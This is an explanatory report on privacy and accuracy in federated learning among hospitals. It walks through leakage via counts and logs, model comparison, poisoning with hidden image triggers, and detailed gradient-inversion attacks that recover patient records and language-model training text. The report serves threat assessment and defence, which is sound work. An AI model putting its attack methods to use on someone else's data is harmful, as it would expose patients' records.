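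DataSHIELD's safeguards can also fail. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* (2026) acknowledges that an authorised researcher with bad intentions might reconstruct some records through an unusual series of calculations, though it reports no known real case. The servers log every analysis, so a hospital could find out who did it.

The Personal Health Train is a broader approach. Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, explains that an algorithm, the "train", goes to "data stations" at the hospitals and works on the records there. The algorithm can run a statistical analysis or train a model, so what leaves the hospital depends on the algorithm.

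### What else leaves the hospital

FLIP's developers list four kinds of data that leave a hospital: updates, patient counts, scores from each round and logs. Some projects also collect label shares, the proportion of X-rays with each diagnosis, to judge whether the hospitals' data are comparable.

Patient counts leave the hospital before training starts, so researchers can check whether there are enough suitable patients, and again to set each hospital's share in the combined model. An exact count can expose a patient. Suppose a researcher asks how many women at hospital E have pneumonia, then repeats the query without women born on a particular date. If the answers are 123 and 122, exactly one woman born on that date has pneumonia.

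FL-Net by default reports any count below 100 as zero and rounds larger counts up to two significant figures, so both 122 and 123 become 130. This makes small differences between two counts harder to detect, but not impossible. A count of 130 stays 130 while 131 becomes 140, so two queries with counts on either side of a rounding boundary still reveal a difference. Hospitals can also make researchers wait between queries.

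A high minimum can also exclude small hospitals. If the project were limited to a disease that 60 of hospital E's patients have, FL-Net would report zero, and by default E would never receive the request to take part. E could lower its minimum, but then it would reveal more.

Hospitals that use OMOP also have to count people rather than rows. *dsOMOP*, a 2025 paper on connecting OMOP databases to DataSHIELD, explains that one patient can have many records in different tables, so three rows may all belong to the same person.

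Label shares can reveal patient counts. If hospital E reports that 1.33% of its 300 patients have a certain disease, anyone can work out that four patients have it.

Validation scores measure how well the model does on records that a hospital kept out of training. They reveal little about any one patient when the set is large. But if hospital E's set includes only one patient with pneumonia, the share of pneumonia cases the model finds can only be 0% or 100%, so anyone who sees that score learns in every round whether the model recognised that patient.

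Logs can carry patient data out of the hospital and are easy to overlook. An error message might include the name of a file the software failed to read, and hospitals sometimes put patient numbers in file names. FL-Net keeps detailed logs at the hospital, and DataSHIELD's developers check that its error messages do not reveal data. The iron deficiency project blocks any transfer out of the site that breaks its rules and records the attempt. The five hospitals could do the same by keeping a short list of what may leave and requiring approval for anything else.

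### Who sees what

The table assumes ordinary federated averaging with a coordinator and encrypted connections, but no further protection.

| | Each hospital's update | Shared model after each round | Counts, scores and logs | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Yes | Yes | Whatever the hospitals send | Yes |
| Another hospital | Only its own | Yes | Its own, plus anything the coordinator passes on | Usually |
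| Eavesdropper on the network | No, if the encryption works | No, if the encryption works | No, but can see who connects and when | Only if somebody publishes it |
| Later user of the model | No | No | Only what the project publishes | Yes, or only its answers |

The coordinator sees more than any other party, and McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that participants must still place some trust in it. They also wrote that updates need not be stored once applied, so the agreement can require the coordinator to delete them after each round, though the hospitals can't easily check that it does. If the coordinator runs on a cloud company's servers, that company may also be able to see the updates.

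The other hospitals do not receive E's update, but they can sometimes calculate it. If hospitals A to D shared their results and knew everyone's share, they could subtract their combined contribution of 1.037 from the new weight of 1.057. That leaves 0.020, and dividing by E's share of 0.01 gives E's value, 2.00. In a federation of two, each hospital could do this alone. FL-Net requires at least three sites by default, so at least two hospitals would have to cooperate.

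An eavesdropper learns little from encrypted traffic, though the time each hospital takes to train may hint at how many records it has. A later user sees only the finished model, or only its answers if the hospitals offer it as an online service.

### Parties that look and parties that tamper

The table covers what each party sees if everyone follows the agreed procedure. Researchers call a party "honest but curious" if it follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. A malicious party also departs from the procedure. For example, the coordinator could send hospital E a different model from everyone else's, designed so that E's update reveals more about its patients.

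Papers that describe a method as secure often make different assumptions about who might misbehave. *MedHE* (2025) covers a curious coordinator and an eavesdropper, but not anyone who tampers. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes a fully trusted coordinator and curious participants. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) covers a malicious coordinator, including one that sends out different models. A method that protects hospital E against the other hospitals may therefore give it no protection against the coordinator.

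*Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that the participants are honest, because regulated organisations have little reason to misbehave. This seems reasonable for hospitals, which have reputations and legal duties, but honest participants can still be hacked. The MONAI flaw matters because an attacker who broke into a coordinator run by an honest university could tamper with everything it sends. The hospitals can make tampering harder by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file, to confirm that they all received the same model.

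A hospital, or someone who has broken into its systems, can also tamper with the shared model. Hospital E's 1% share normally gives it little influence, but the formula doesn't limit the value it can return. If E returned 102 instead of 2, the shared weight would be 1.00 higher. E could also exaggerate its number of patients to increase its share. The coordinator can look for updates that differ greatly from the rest, but a hospital with unusual patients may also send such updates.

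### What hospitals gain by not making a central copy

The most certain benefit of federated training is that it creates no extra copy of the records. Hackers who broke into the coordinator's storage would find models and perhaps updates, but no X-rays.

Federated training avoids a central copy of the records, but it adds software at every site, so the total risk may not fall. Suppose the hospitals hold records on 30,000 patients in total, and any store of records has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes everything in it (an invented figure). The hospitals' own systems would then expose 300 patients a year on average, with or without the project, and a central copy would expose another 300. If the federated software raised each hospital's risk from 1% to 2%, it would also expose another 300.

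The largest breach would usually still be smaller, because breaking into hospital A exposes 12,000 patients rather than 30,000. The exception is a flaw in the shared software that lets an attacker into all five hospitals. The security gain therefore depends on how well the hospitals isolate and update that software.

Federated learning also makes it harder to reuse the records for another purpose. Whoever runs a central store could start a new project without the hospitals noticing. In a federation, each new project has to run on the hospitals' computers, and each hospital can refuse. This safeguard works only if somebody reads the requests, and FL-Net lets hospitals approve them automatically. It also doesn't cover the finished model, which anyone with a copy can adapt for another purpose. Jacquemin adds that keeping data local does not in itself prevent harmful inferences or discrimination.

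Hospitals also keep more control over individual records. Jacquemin pointed out in 2025 that withdrawing consent is simpler when a patient's data exist in only one institution. The hospital can exclude the record from the next round and has no copies abroad to track down. FL-Net also logs which patients' records each project used, so a hospital can tell patients whether theirs were included.

A model already trained on the record is harder to correct. Ellrott and colleagues suggest planning for "unlearning", which means removing a participant's influence from the model, and testing whether the project can return to an earlier version. If a patient at hospital B withdrew after round 60, returning to an earlier version would not help much, because hospital B would have trained on that patient's X-ray since the first round. Only the version from before training began would be free of its influence.

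## Checking the model against local and pooled training

When training ends, the five hospitals do not yet know whether the shared model was worth the effort. Hospital A could have trained a model on its own 12,000 patients without signing agreements, installing extra software or sending updates outside the hospital, so the shared model has to perform better than the model each hospital could build alone. The hospitals would also like to know how much worse it performs than a model trained on pooled records.

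### Which models to compare, and where

Before training starts, each hospital sets aside some of its patients, often 20%, as a test set. It has to split its records by patient, not by image, because a model trained on one X-ray of a patient may recognise the same patient in another. Each hospital then trains a local model, with the same design as the shared model, on only its own remaining patients. The hospitals score the shared model and the local models on the test patients at every site.

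The group also needs an outside hospital, F, that took no part in training, because the test images at A to E share the quirks of the training images. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* notes that models perform poorly at unseen hospitals whose equipment and patients differ from those in the development data.

Testing six models at six hospitals gives 36 scores. Some of those tests carry a privacy risk, because testing hospital E's own model at hospital A means giving A a model trained only on E's 300 patients. If E refuses, it can still compare that model with the shared one on its own test patients.

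A pooled model is harder to get than a local one, since hospitals that could pool their records would have less need for federated learning. The group can estimate the gap between federated and pooled training by splitting a public X-ray collection into five unequal parts, or by pooling the records of any two hospitals that may lawfully do so.

The most common score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Other scores, such as accuracy, depend on the cut-off above which the software reports disease. Every score needs a margin of error, especially at hospital E, which has only 60 test patients. If six of them have pneumonia, missing one lowers the share of cases found from 100% to 83%.

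The hospitals should not use the test patients to decide which round's model to keep, because the chosen model's score would then be partly due to luck. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) shortlisted models by their scores at the participating sites, then compared them on cases from outside those sites.

### Why uneven data slow or bias training

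Differences in size, patients, machines and labelling can leave the shared model in the wrong place even when everybody follows the procedure.

Two hypothetical hospitals of equal size, X and Y, use a model with one weight, *w*. X's error is (*w* − 1)², so its best weight is 1. Y's error is 4 × (*w* − 3)², so its best weight is 3, and its error grows four times as fast as X's when the weight moves away from its best value. The two hospitals' average error is lowest at *w* = 2.6.

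If each hospital trains until it reaches its own best weight, they return 1 and 3, and the coordinator averages them to 2. Both start the next round from 2 and return 1 and 3 again, so the shared weight stays at 2 however many rounds they run. The average error is then 2.5, although 1.6 was achievable.

If each hospital takes only one small step per round, the shared weight settles at 2.6, but only after many more rounds. Uneven data therefore make training slow or biased, depending on how much each hospital trains between rounds.

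One remedy is to change how the coordinator combines the updates. In the earlier five-hospital example, counting every hospital equally would have made the shared weight 1.21 instead of 1.057, because hospital E would count for 20% instead of 1%. That helps E, but it also gives 300 patients as much influence on the model as 12,000.

More elaborate methods adjust how they combine the sites' models to suit the data. The iron deficiency project joined a Dutch hospital and Britain's blood service, whose patients differed in case mix and in the reason for testing. *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* found that one such method, FedMAP, beat size-weighted averaging on every reported measure.

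Another remedy is to let each hospital keep part of the model to itself. In FedPer, the hospitals share most of the model but each trains its own final layers, which turn the image features into a diagnosis. A hospital can also continue training the finished shared model on its own records. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* suggests that hospitals with little data start from the shared model and rely more on local training as their records accumulate. The drawback is that the group no longer has one model to test and approve, and hospital F has no local part to use.

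### How accurate federated models are

Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*, collected 8,149 comparisons from 160 studies published up to March 2024. Most of the decentralised models were federated, and the rest used related methods. Models trained on pooled data outperformed the decentralised models in 78% of comparisons on accuracy but only 51% on AUC. The decentralised models outperformed models trained at a single site in 83% of comparisons on accuracy and 82% on AUC.

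The difference between accuracy and AUC probably reflects the cut-off. A shared model may rank a hospital's patients correctly but score all of them slightly too high, so a cut-off chosen for the whole group of hospitals produces false alarms. The hospital can often correct this easily by choosing a cut-off based on its own patients.

The size of the gap matters more than how often one model beats the other. When both models reached at least 0.80, the review's threshold for clinical use, the pooled model typically led by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. But in up to 18% of comparisons, only the pooled model reached 0.80. In those cases the gap was largest for sensitivity, the share of sick patients that a model finds, at a median of 16 points. This is a serious weakness in a pneumonia classifier, and it suggests the five hospitals should not rely on AUC alone.

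The 2026 comparison by Manjah and colleagues shows how much the results depend on the unevenness of the data. They split MIMIC-IV, a large American collection of hospital records, into artificial hospitals and predicted which patients would return within 30 days. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the worst hospital's accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Uneven split | More even split |
|---|---|---|
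| Each hospital alone | 0.762 (0.717) | 0.731 (0.716) |
| Federated averaging | 0.806 (0.757) | 0.842 (0.839) |
| FedPer (partly local) | 0.831 (0.822) | 0.841 (0.836) |

A model trained on pooled data reached an accuracy of 0.86. When data were spread fairly evenly across hospitals, both federated methods came within about two percentage points of that, and keeping part of the model local made no difference. When data were uneven, FedPer raised accuracy at the worst hospital from 0.757 to 0.822, a gain that an average over all hospitals would partly hide. Accuracy is a weak measure for this task, because if 15% of patients returned (a hypothetical figure), a model that predicted no returns would score 0.85.

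Real data from two countries gave a less encouraging result. Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues, in *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, used Danish and Norwegian registries to predict which patients would die within a year of surgery. They tested all three models on patients from both countries:

| Model | AUC, Danish patients | AUC, Norwegian patients |
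|---|---|---|
| Federated | 0.805 | 0.791 |
| Denmark alone | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Norway alone | 0.784 | 0.802 |

Denmark gained nothing by joining, and its own model did as well in Norway as the federated one. Norway's own model did slightly better at home than the federated model, though the margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance. The best support for the claim in the study's title, that federated learning improves generalisability, comes from a second measure, relative precision-recall. On this measure, the federated model's scores in the two countries differed by 0.14, compared with 0.24 for the Danish model and 0.40 for the Norwegian one. The study had no outside test, so it cannot show how any of the models would do in a third country.

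The type of model may explain part of this. The Danish–Norwegian team used logistic regression, which has few weights and can already be trained well on a single large registry. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, compared model types across 21 Brazilian hospitals with 17,022 patients. Federation raised the average AUC by only 0.002 for logistic regression, but by 0.060 for a small neural network and 0.053 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. An X-ray classifier is a neural network with far more weights, so the five hospitals have more reason to expect a gain.

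The Brazilian gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure* (2026) found the same pattern across 25 centres. The average AUC rose from 0.845 to 0.872, 24 of the 25 centres improved, and those with the weakest local models improved most. Some of that pattern is chance, since a centre whose first score was unluckily low will tend to score higher the second time. Hospital E can still expect to gain a lot, but hospital A may gain little on its own patients. A's best reason to join may be to get a model that works on other hospitals' patients.

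### How many systems run in real hospitals

Reviews have found that few federated learning studies connect real hospitals. *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare* (Santos and Keane, 2026) cites a 2024 review in which only 5.2% of studies involved real clinical application. That review covered 612 studies, according to *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), so about 32 of them did. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) found six real distributed systems among 68 studies. All seven brain tumour segmentation studies it tabulates used versions of the same public dataset.

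Santos and Keane propose that each paper state its level on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 splits one dataset artificially, as in the MIMIC-IV comparison. Level 2 gathers data from several hospitals in one place, then splits it again. Real federation starts at level 3, where institutions train a model together while each keeps its own data. Simulations are useful for choosing a method and are often the only way to get a pooled comparison, but they leave out firewalls, slow sites and mislabelled images.

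The EXAM study was one of two early deployments that showed federated learning could work at scale. As reported in *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021), it used X-rays and electronic records from 20 sites to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. It is the closest precedent for the five hospitals' classifier.

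Pati and colleagues trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. They compared it with a public model trained on 231 cases. On cases from outside hospitals, overlap with the experts' outlines of the tumour core was 27% higher for their model than for the public one. This shows the value of more data, but it does not compare the model with pooled training.

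The gains also levelled off. An intermediate model trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites did about as well on outside cases as the final model, with no statistically significant difference. The final model also did not clearly beat a simple ensemble that combined the predictions of models trained separately by the four largest sites. An ensemble needs no repeated rounds of training across sites, so hospitals should include one in their comparison before committing to months of federated training.

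The German RACOON network compared federated models, ensembles and local models for outlining lung disease in CT scans at six university hospitals. In *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024) found that federated models generally ranked above ensembles, and both ranked above local models. The best results came from averaging the federated model's predictions with those of the hospital's own model. Adding more hospitals did not always help, because they had labelled their scans differently.

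The results also suggest that a hospital can benefit without joining. At the three hospitals with manual labels, this combination reached an overlap of 0.47 (1 would be perfect). When a hospital stayed out and combined its own model with one the other two had trained, the overlap was 0.46. If hospital A expects to get the finished model anyway, it may see little reason to take part, and the other four would then lose 40% of the patients.

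Several newer projects run across real institutional boundaries:

- A Heidelberg–Utrecht project trains a model to outline organs in children who need radiotherapy. The hospitals' firewalls blocked a direct connection, so Heidelberg exchanged model weights through a cloud storage service, according to *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026). The workaround added one more place where updates were stored.
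- CODA connects nine hospitals in Québec with records on more than a million patients, according to Garcia-Dias and colleagues.
- DataTools4Heart began testing its cardiology platform on real records at seven European hospitals in 2026. ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* reports that the team adapted its software to catch coding errors earlier and is comparing ways to handle missing data. It gives no accuracy results.

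### What nobody can inspect

When records stay at the hospitals, no one person can look at all of them. In the brain tumour study, staff at Site 48 had outlined some tumours wrongly. Large errors lowered the overall score, so the researchers caught them during training. They found subtler ones, including Site 48's, only after training, by looking for sites with unusually low scores. Site 48's errors do not seem to have harmed the shared model, but one bad site among 71 has much less influence than one among five.

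A low local score is also an unreliable sign that the shared model is poor. If hospital D labels pneumonia from discharge codes that are often wrong, its test labels will be wrong in the same way as its training labels. D's own model may then learn the coding habits and score higher than the shared model on D's test data. To detect this, radiologists from several hospitals could label the same small set of public or synthetic X-rays and compare their answers.

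Hospitals can also compare summaries of their labels without seeing each other's scans. Bujotzek and colleagues counted the separate patches in each hospital's outlines. Three hospitals had drawn their outlines by hand and three had corrected the output of software. The corrected outlines contained many more patches.

Duplicate patients are harder to find when the data isn't pooled. If a patient had X-rays at hospitals C and D, D might train on one while C uses another for testing, which makes the shared model look better than it is. The risk is small when the hospitals are spread across five countries and larger when they are in one city. The hospitals could use private set intersection to look for patients they have in common.

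A good average can also hide poor results for some groups of patients, such as older women or people X-rayed on portable machines. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* reviewed 22 studies, and none reported a formal analysis of subgroups or fairness. The RACOON researchers left demographic details out of their comparison because the scans were pseudonymised.

Privacy rules against reporting small counts make these checks harder. Hospital E may have only four pneumonia patients over eighty in its test set, so it could not publish its results for them. The five hospitals can instead add up the cases the model found and missed in this age group and publish only the totals. The totals show whether the model performs poorly for older patients overall, but they can hide poor performance at one hospital.

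### Deliberately corrupted updates

Poisoning means deliberately corrupting the shared model by training on falsified records or sending a false update. The coordinator can limit the damage by capping the size of any update or taking the median of the returned weights instead of the average. In the five-hospital example the median is 1.10, and it stays there if hospital E returns 102 instead of 2.00. But using the median also limits E's influence when E is honest, so methods that resist attackers can disadvantage small hospitals.

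A careful attacker would avoid extreme values. Someone at hospital D could add a small white square to some X-rays of sick patients and label them healthy. The model might then learn to call any X-ray with that square healthy. Capping and medians make this harder, but ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it because no test image contains the square.

The coordinator can also combine the updates with one hospital left out at a time and ask the sites to test each resulting model. If leaving out one hospital improves the scores at all the others, someone should examine that hospital's data. The coordinator must see each hospital's update to do this, so cryptography that hides individual updates would prevent the check and hide a poisoned update too.

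### How failure shows

Several faults produce the same symptom, so a score can tell the hospitals where to look but seldom what is wrong.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital scores low in every round | Wrong labels, badly prepared images, unusual patients | Radiologists there inspect a sample of images |
| All scores fall after one round | Software fault or corrupted update | Return to the last good model and leave out one hospital at a time |
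| Good AUC but many false alarms at one site | Unsuitable cut-off | Choose a local cut-off and test it on new patients |
| High scores at A to E, low at F | Model learned quirks of the five hospitals | Do not offer it to other hospitals |
| Scores look too good | Same patients in training and testing | Check the split and look for duplicates |

Automatic checks are useful but will miss some faults. Bujotzek and colleagues describe invalid data that passed validation and showed up only as worse results at particular sites, so staff had to inspect the records by hand. The hospitals should agree in advance who will inspect records at each site and how quickly. Before seeing any scores, they should also decide how much better the shared model must be than a local one. If they add noise to protect patients, they need to repeat the whole comparison with the noise included, because it usually reduces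 accuracy.

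## Testing what a hospital's update reveals

Test scores measure how well the shared model works, but not what the coordinator could learn about patients during training. Gradient inversion is an attack that works back from an update to the records that produced it. The hospitals can test how well this attack works against their own set-up before they train on real patient data.

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which patients with heart failure would return to hospital. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project went no further. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) cite the case in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* to argue that such decisions need better evidence about when the attack works.

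### Reading a record off a gradient

An update carries data because the software calculates it from the records. The clearest case is a fully connected layer, a common building block made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results, and then adds a number called the bias, which does not depend on the input:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Training adjusts the bias as well as the weights. Raising b by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising w₁ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01 × x₁. A change in w₁ therefore has x₁ times the effect of the same change in b, which gives

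gradient for w₁ = gradient for b × x₁

and likewise for the other weights.

Suppose a hospital trains on one invented patient with three inputs: the whiteness of a patch of lung (0.62), the share of the lung affected (0.30) and whether the patient smokes (1 for yes). If the bias gradient is −0.5, the weight gradients are −0.31, −0.15 and −0.5. Anyone who sees these four numbers can divide the last three by the first to recover 0.62, 0.30 and 1, without knowing the diagnosis or the rest of the model. The division also works if the hospital sends the changes in its weights and bias instead of the gradient, because the step size cancels out. Repeating the step on the same patient does not hide the inputs either, because plain gradient descent changes the weights and bias in the same proportions at every step.

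Training software normally averages gradients over a batch, the group of records used in one training step. With two patients in the batch, dividing one gradient by another no longer recovers either patient's record. Averaging would halve all the gradients but leave their ratios unchanged, so the table shows their sums.

| | Bias gradient | Weight gradients | Weight ÷ bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | −0.5 | −0.31, −0.15, −0.50 | 0.62, 0.30, 1 |
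| Patient 2 | −0.3 | −0.06, −0.15, 0 | 0.20, 0.50, 0 |
| Both | −0.8 | −0.37, −0.30, −0.50 | 0.4625, 0.375, 0.625 |

The result is a weighted mixture, 62.5% patient 1 and 37.5% patient 2, because patient 1 contributed 0.5 of the total 0.8. The third number, 0.625, shows that it is a mixture, because a single patient's smoking value can only be 0 or 1. If patient 2's bias gradient had been +0.3, the division would have returned 1.25, 0 and 2.5, but inputs must lie between 0 and 1.

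Many networks apply a function called a ReLU to each neuron's output z. If z is negative, the ReLU changes it to zero, and that record adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. If z is positive for only one patient, anyone who sees the neuron's gradient can therefore recover that patient's record exactly, however large the batch is. A layer may have a thousand neurons, so there are many chances for this to happen.

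One recovered record can lead to others. Suppose another neuron was on only for patient 1 and revealed that record. The coordinator knows the model, so it can calculate patient 1's row in the table and subtract it from the bottom row. That leaves patient 2's row, and division recovers patient 2's record. The calculation also requires patient 1's diagnosis, but the coordinator can try each possible diagnosis and keep the one that reproduces the observed gradient. A mixture of records normally won't reproduce the gradient with any diagnosis, so the same check confirms that a recovered record is real.

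*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) automates this procedure and tests it after a single training step on a network with two fully connected layers, the first with 1,000 neurons. The table gives the results for a coordinator that only observes, on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection.

| Images in the batch | Share recovered exactly | Number recovered |
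|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.7% | 64 |
| 128 | 94.7% | 121 |
| 300 | 11.9% | 36 |
| 1,024 | 0.7% | 7 |

As the batches grew, the share of images recovered fell, but the number recovered rose to 121 at a batch of 128 and then fell. A batch of 300, all of hospital E's patients, still revealed about 36 images.

In a batch of 256, the attack recovered 61 images, mostly ones unlike the rest, such as very dark photographs. These images activated neurons that few others did. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a child among adults or a patient with a metal implant.

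The five hospitals' classifier would be harder to attack. The network in these tests was untrained and its first layer was fully connected, whereas X-ray models often begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers and several local training steps to future work. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) reports that exact recovery weakens considerably with convolutional layers, large inputs and several records, but proposes ways to extend the attack to convolutional layers and large inputs.

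Hospitals can keep a large existing model fixed and train only a small final layer, as in the UK–Thailand test. That layer's inputs are features, numbers that the fixed model calculated from the X-ray, rather than pixels. Division would return one patient's features at most. That is still a risk, because anyone who has the fixed model and a person's X-ray can calculate that person's features and look for a match.

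The diagnosis can be easier to recover than the image. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and a model gives probabilities of 0.7 for healthy, 0.2 for pneumonia and 0.1 for another disease. With cross-entropy, the usual training error for classifiers, the negative gradient for each output's bias is 1 minus the probability for the correct answer and 0 minus the probability for the others. That gives −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1, and the only positive number marks the diagnosis. For a batch, the average negative gradient is the share of patients with each diagnosis minus the model's average probability for it. If the average probability of pneumonia is 0.20 and the average negative gradient is +0.10, then 30% of the batch has pneumonia.

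### Adjusting an invented image until it fits

When division does not work, an attacker can guess. In the one-weight model from the start of this report, the weight was 0.5, the patient had pneumonia, and the gradient was 0.96. An attacker who tries a whiteness of 0.5 gets a gradient of 0.75, which is too low. Trying 0.9 gives 0.99, which is too high, and 0.8 gives exactly 0.96.

For an image, the attacker starts with random noise and calculates the gradient the model would produce for it. Software then changes every pixel slightly, in the direction that brings this gradient closer to the hospital's, and repeats the process about ten thousand times. In symbols, the attacker looks for the image *x* that minimises

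distance(gradient of *x*, hospital's gradient) + λ × R(*x*)

R(*x*) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. The simplest version penalises large jumps between neighbouring pixels, since real images are mostly smooth. Other attackers use an image generator trained on similar pictures. Both methods help the attacker choose between the many different images that can produce nearly the same gradient.

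Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), and their public code attacked small, simple networks. Geiping and colleagues improved it in 2020 by comparing only the direction of the two gradients, not their size, and adding the smoothness penalty. Their version worked on larger images and on ResNet, a widely used family of image models.

In 2021 Huang and colleagues pointed out that the strongest attacks relied on knowledge an attacker might not have. These attacks assumed the attacker knew the correct label of each image and the averages that the model's batch normalisation layers had calculated from the private batch. These layers rescale the numbers inside the model using the mean and spread of the current batch.

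The second assumption is weaker than it looks if hospitals send their normalisation averages along with the weights. The software usually updates each running average by adding 90% of the old value to 10% of the new batch's mean. Valadi and colleagues show that a coordinator can recover the batch's mean by taking 10 times the returned average minus 9 times the one it sent out. If it sent out 0.50 and got back 0.53, the batch mean was 0.80. The formula is exact only after one local step. Hospitals can withhold these averages, but Valadi and colleagues also had some success with averages estimated from other images.

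Hatamizadeh and colleagues (2023) applied the attack to medical images, using models trained in the normal way. Valadi and colleagues object that the reconstructions rely heavily on prior knowledge of how the body looks, which does not transfer easily to ordinary photographs. This limitation gives hospitals little protection, since every chest X-ray has two lungs, a heart and ribs in roughly the same places. An attack that uses detailed knowledge of chest anatomy will produce a convincing X-ray even if it has recovered nothing about the patient, so measuring the leak requires comparing the reconstruction with the real image.

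### How realistic the attacks are

The sceptics' main evidence is the study by Valadi and colleagues, first released in August 2025 and since revised. It assumes a coordinator that observes but does not tamper, and its other conditions favour the attacker. In most tests the hospital took one training step on one image, and the attacker knew the image's label.

Of five modern image models trained on ImageNet, only Swin-T yielded a partly recognisable picture, and with two images in the batch it yielded only noise. The other four yielded faint colours at best. Three object detectors, which locate things in a picture, resisted reconstruction whenever they were trained in the normal way. The paper concludes that reconstructing images is improbable with modern, well-optimised models, even with one image per batch.

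Small design choices affected whether an update leaked images. One version of ResNet-18 leaked recognisable images from batches of 16, while another of the same depth and size did not. They differed in whether normalisation came before or after the layer's main calculation. The resistant version became vulnerable when the hospital froze its normalisation averages during training, which projects sometimes do deliberately, for example when fine-tuning an existing model on small batches.

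Five of the seven authors work for Scaleout Systems, a company that develops federated learning software and has an interest in this conclusion. The team strengthened the attack before reporting that it failed, which makes the negative results more convincing. But they tested each setting on only one target and did not test attackers who have an image generator. They also warn that their conclusions do not cover common medical imaging set-ups, because the small networks, low-resolution images and older designs used there resemble the settings they found vulnerable.

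Real hospitals also take many local steps, which usually makes their data harder to recover. In the earlier example, hospital E takes 15 per round and hospital A takes 600. The coordinator sees only the weights before the first step and after the last. Each step uses a gradient calculated at different weights, so an attack that treats the whole change as one gradient fits it less well as the steps add up, as *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) explains. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) also found recovery much harder after several steps, and notes that most attacks had assumed only one.

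However, more local steps do not always protect patient records. Attacks on tables and text have recovered records exactly after several local steps, which is a good reason to test the planned number of steps instead of assuming it is safe.

### Tables and text

Tabular data, such as age, blood pressure and postcode, used to look safer than images, because an attacker can recognise a face in a blurred reconstruction but cannot tell by looking whether a recovered age of 47 should have been 52. TabLeak, an earlier attack from 2023, repeats the reconstruction ten to thirty times and treats the values that vary least as the most reliable. This is slow, and low variation is only a rough guide to whether a value is correct.

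*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attack that uses a mathematical test to confirm when it has isolated a record. The coordinator has to tamper with the model, choosing weights that separate one record from the next over several rounds. With a small fully connected network and a participant who trained on 2,048 census records in a single step per round, the attack recovered every record exactly in 11 rounds.

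Local training made the attack less accurate but did not stop it. When the participant held 1,024 records and trained for one to five epochs (passes through the records), the attack recovered between 25% and 84% of the records in 30 rounds. It also returned some false records, generally fewer than a fifth of the total. The choice of model is realistic, since small fully connected networks are common for tabular data. The assumption that the coordinator tampers and the hospitals do not check is doubtful.

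Before training, a hospital can check the model it receives for tampering. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a statistical test that a participant runs on the weights, and reports that it flags even subtle changes. Comparing checksums with other hospitals is not enough, because the coordinator may have sent all of them the same tampered model.

Text is more exposed for a different reason. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can test each one and get a clear yes or no. In some models, the gradient for the input layer has a row for each token, and the row is zero if the token did not occur. The nonzero rows therefore show which tokens appear in the hospital's notes. Even without the sentences, the name of a rare drug among those tokens is revealing.

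*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) recovered text from one gradient of Gemma, a family of language models from Google, with an attacker who only observes. The reconstructions scored 98.8 out of 100 for token overlap with the original on single texts of 16 tokens, and 92.2 with eight texts per batch. On a Gemma model that reads a whole text at once, the score fell from 90.8 for one text to 60.3 for sixteen, and the word order suffered more. But 16 tokens is only about a line of a discharge summary. An older method, DAGER, could also recover whole batches exactly, but *SOMP* (2026) reports that it becomes computationally impractical with longer texts and larger batches.

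*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack that a participant can carry out without the coordinator's help. Every participant receives the shared model before and after a round, so each can calculate the average update and subtract its own contribution. In the five-hospital example, hospital D would be left with the average of the other four. The attacker then extracts the list of tokens, builds likely sentences from them and checks whether each sentence's gradient is present in the average. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and repeats the process.

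With four other participants, each training on 32 texts of 16 tokens, the attack recovered 100 of the 128 texts exactly and returned no false ones. The first pass found 51 and later passes found the other 49. The attack also worked on medical text from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

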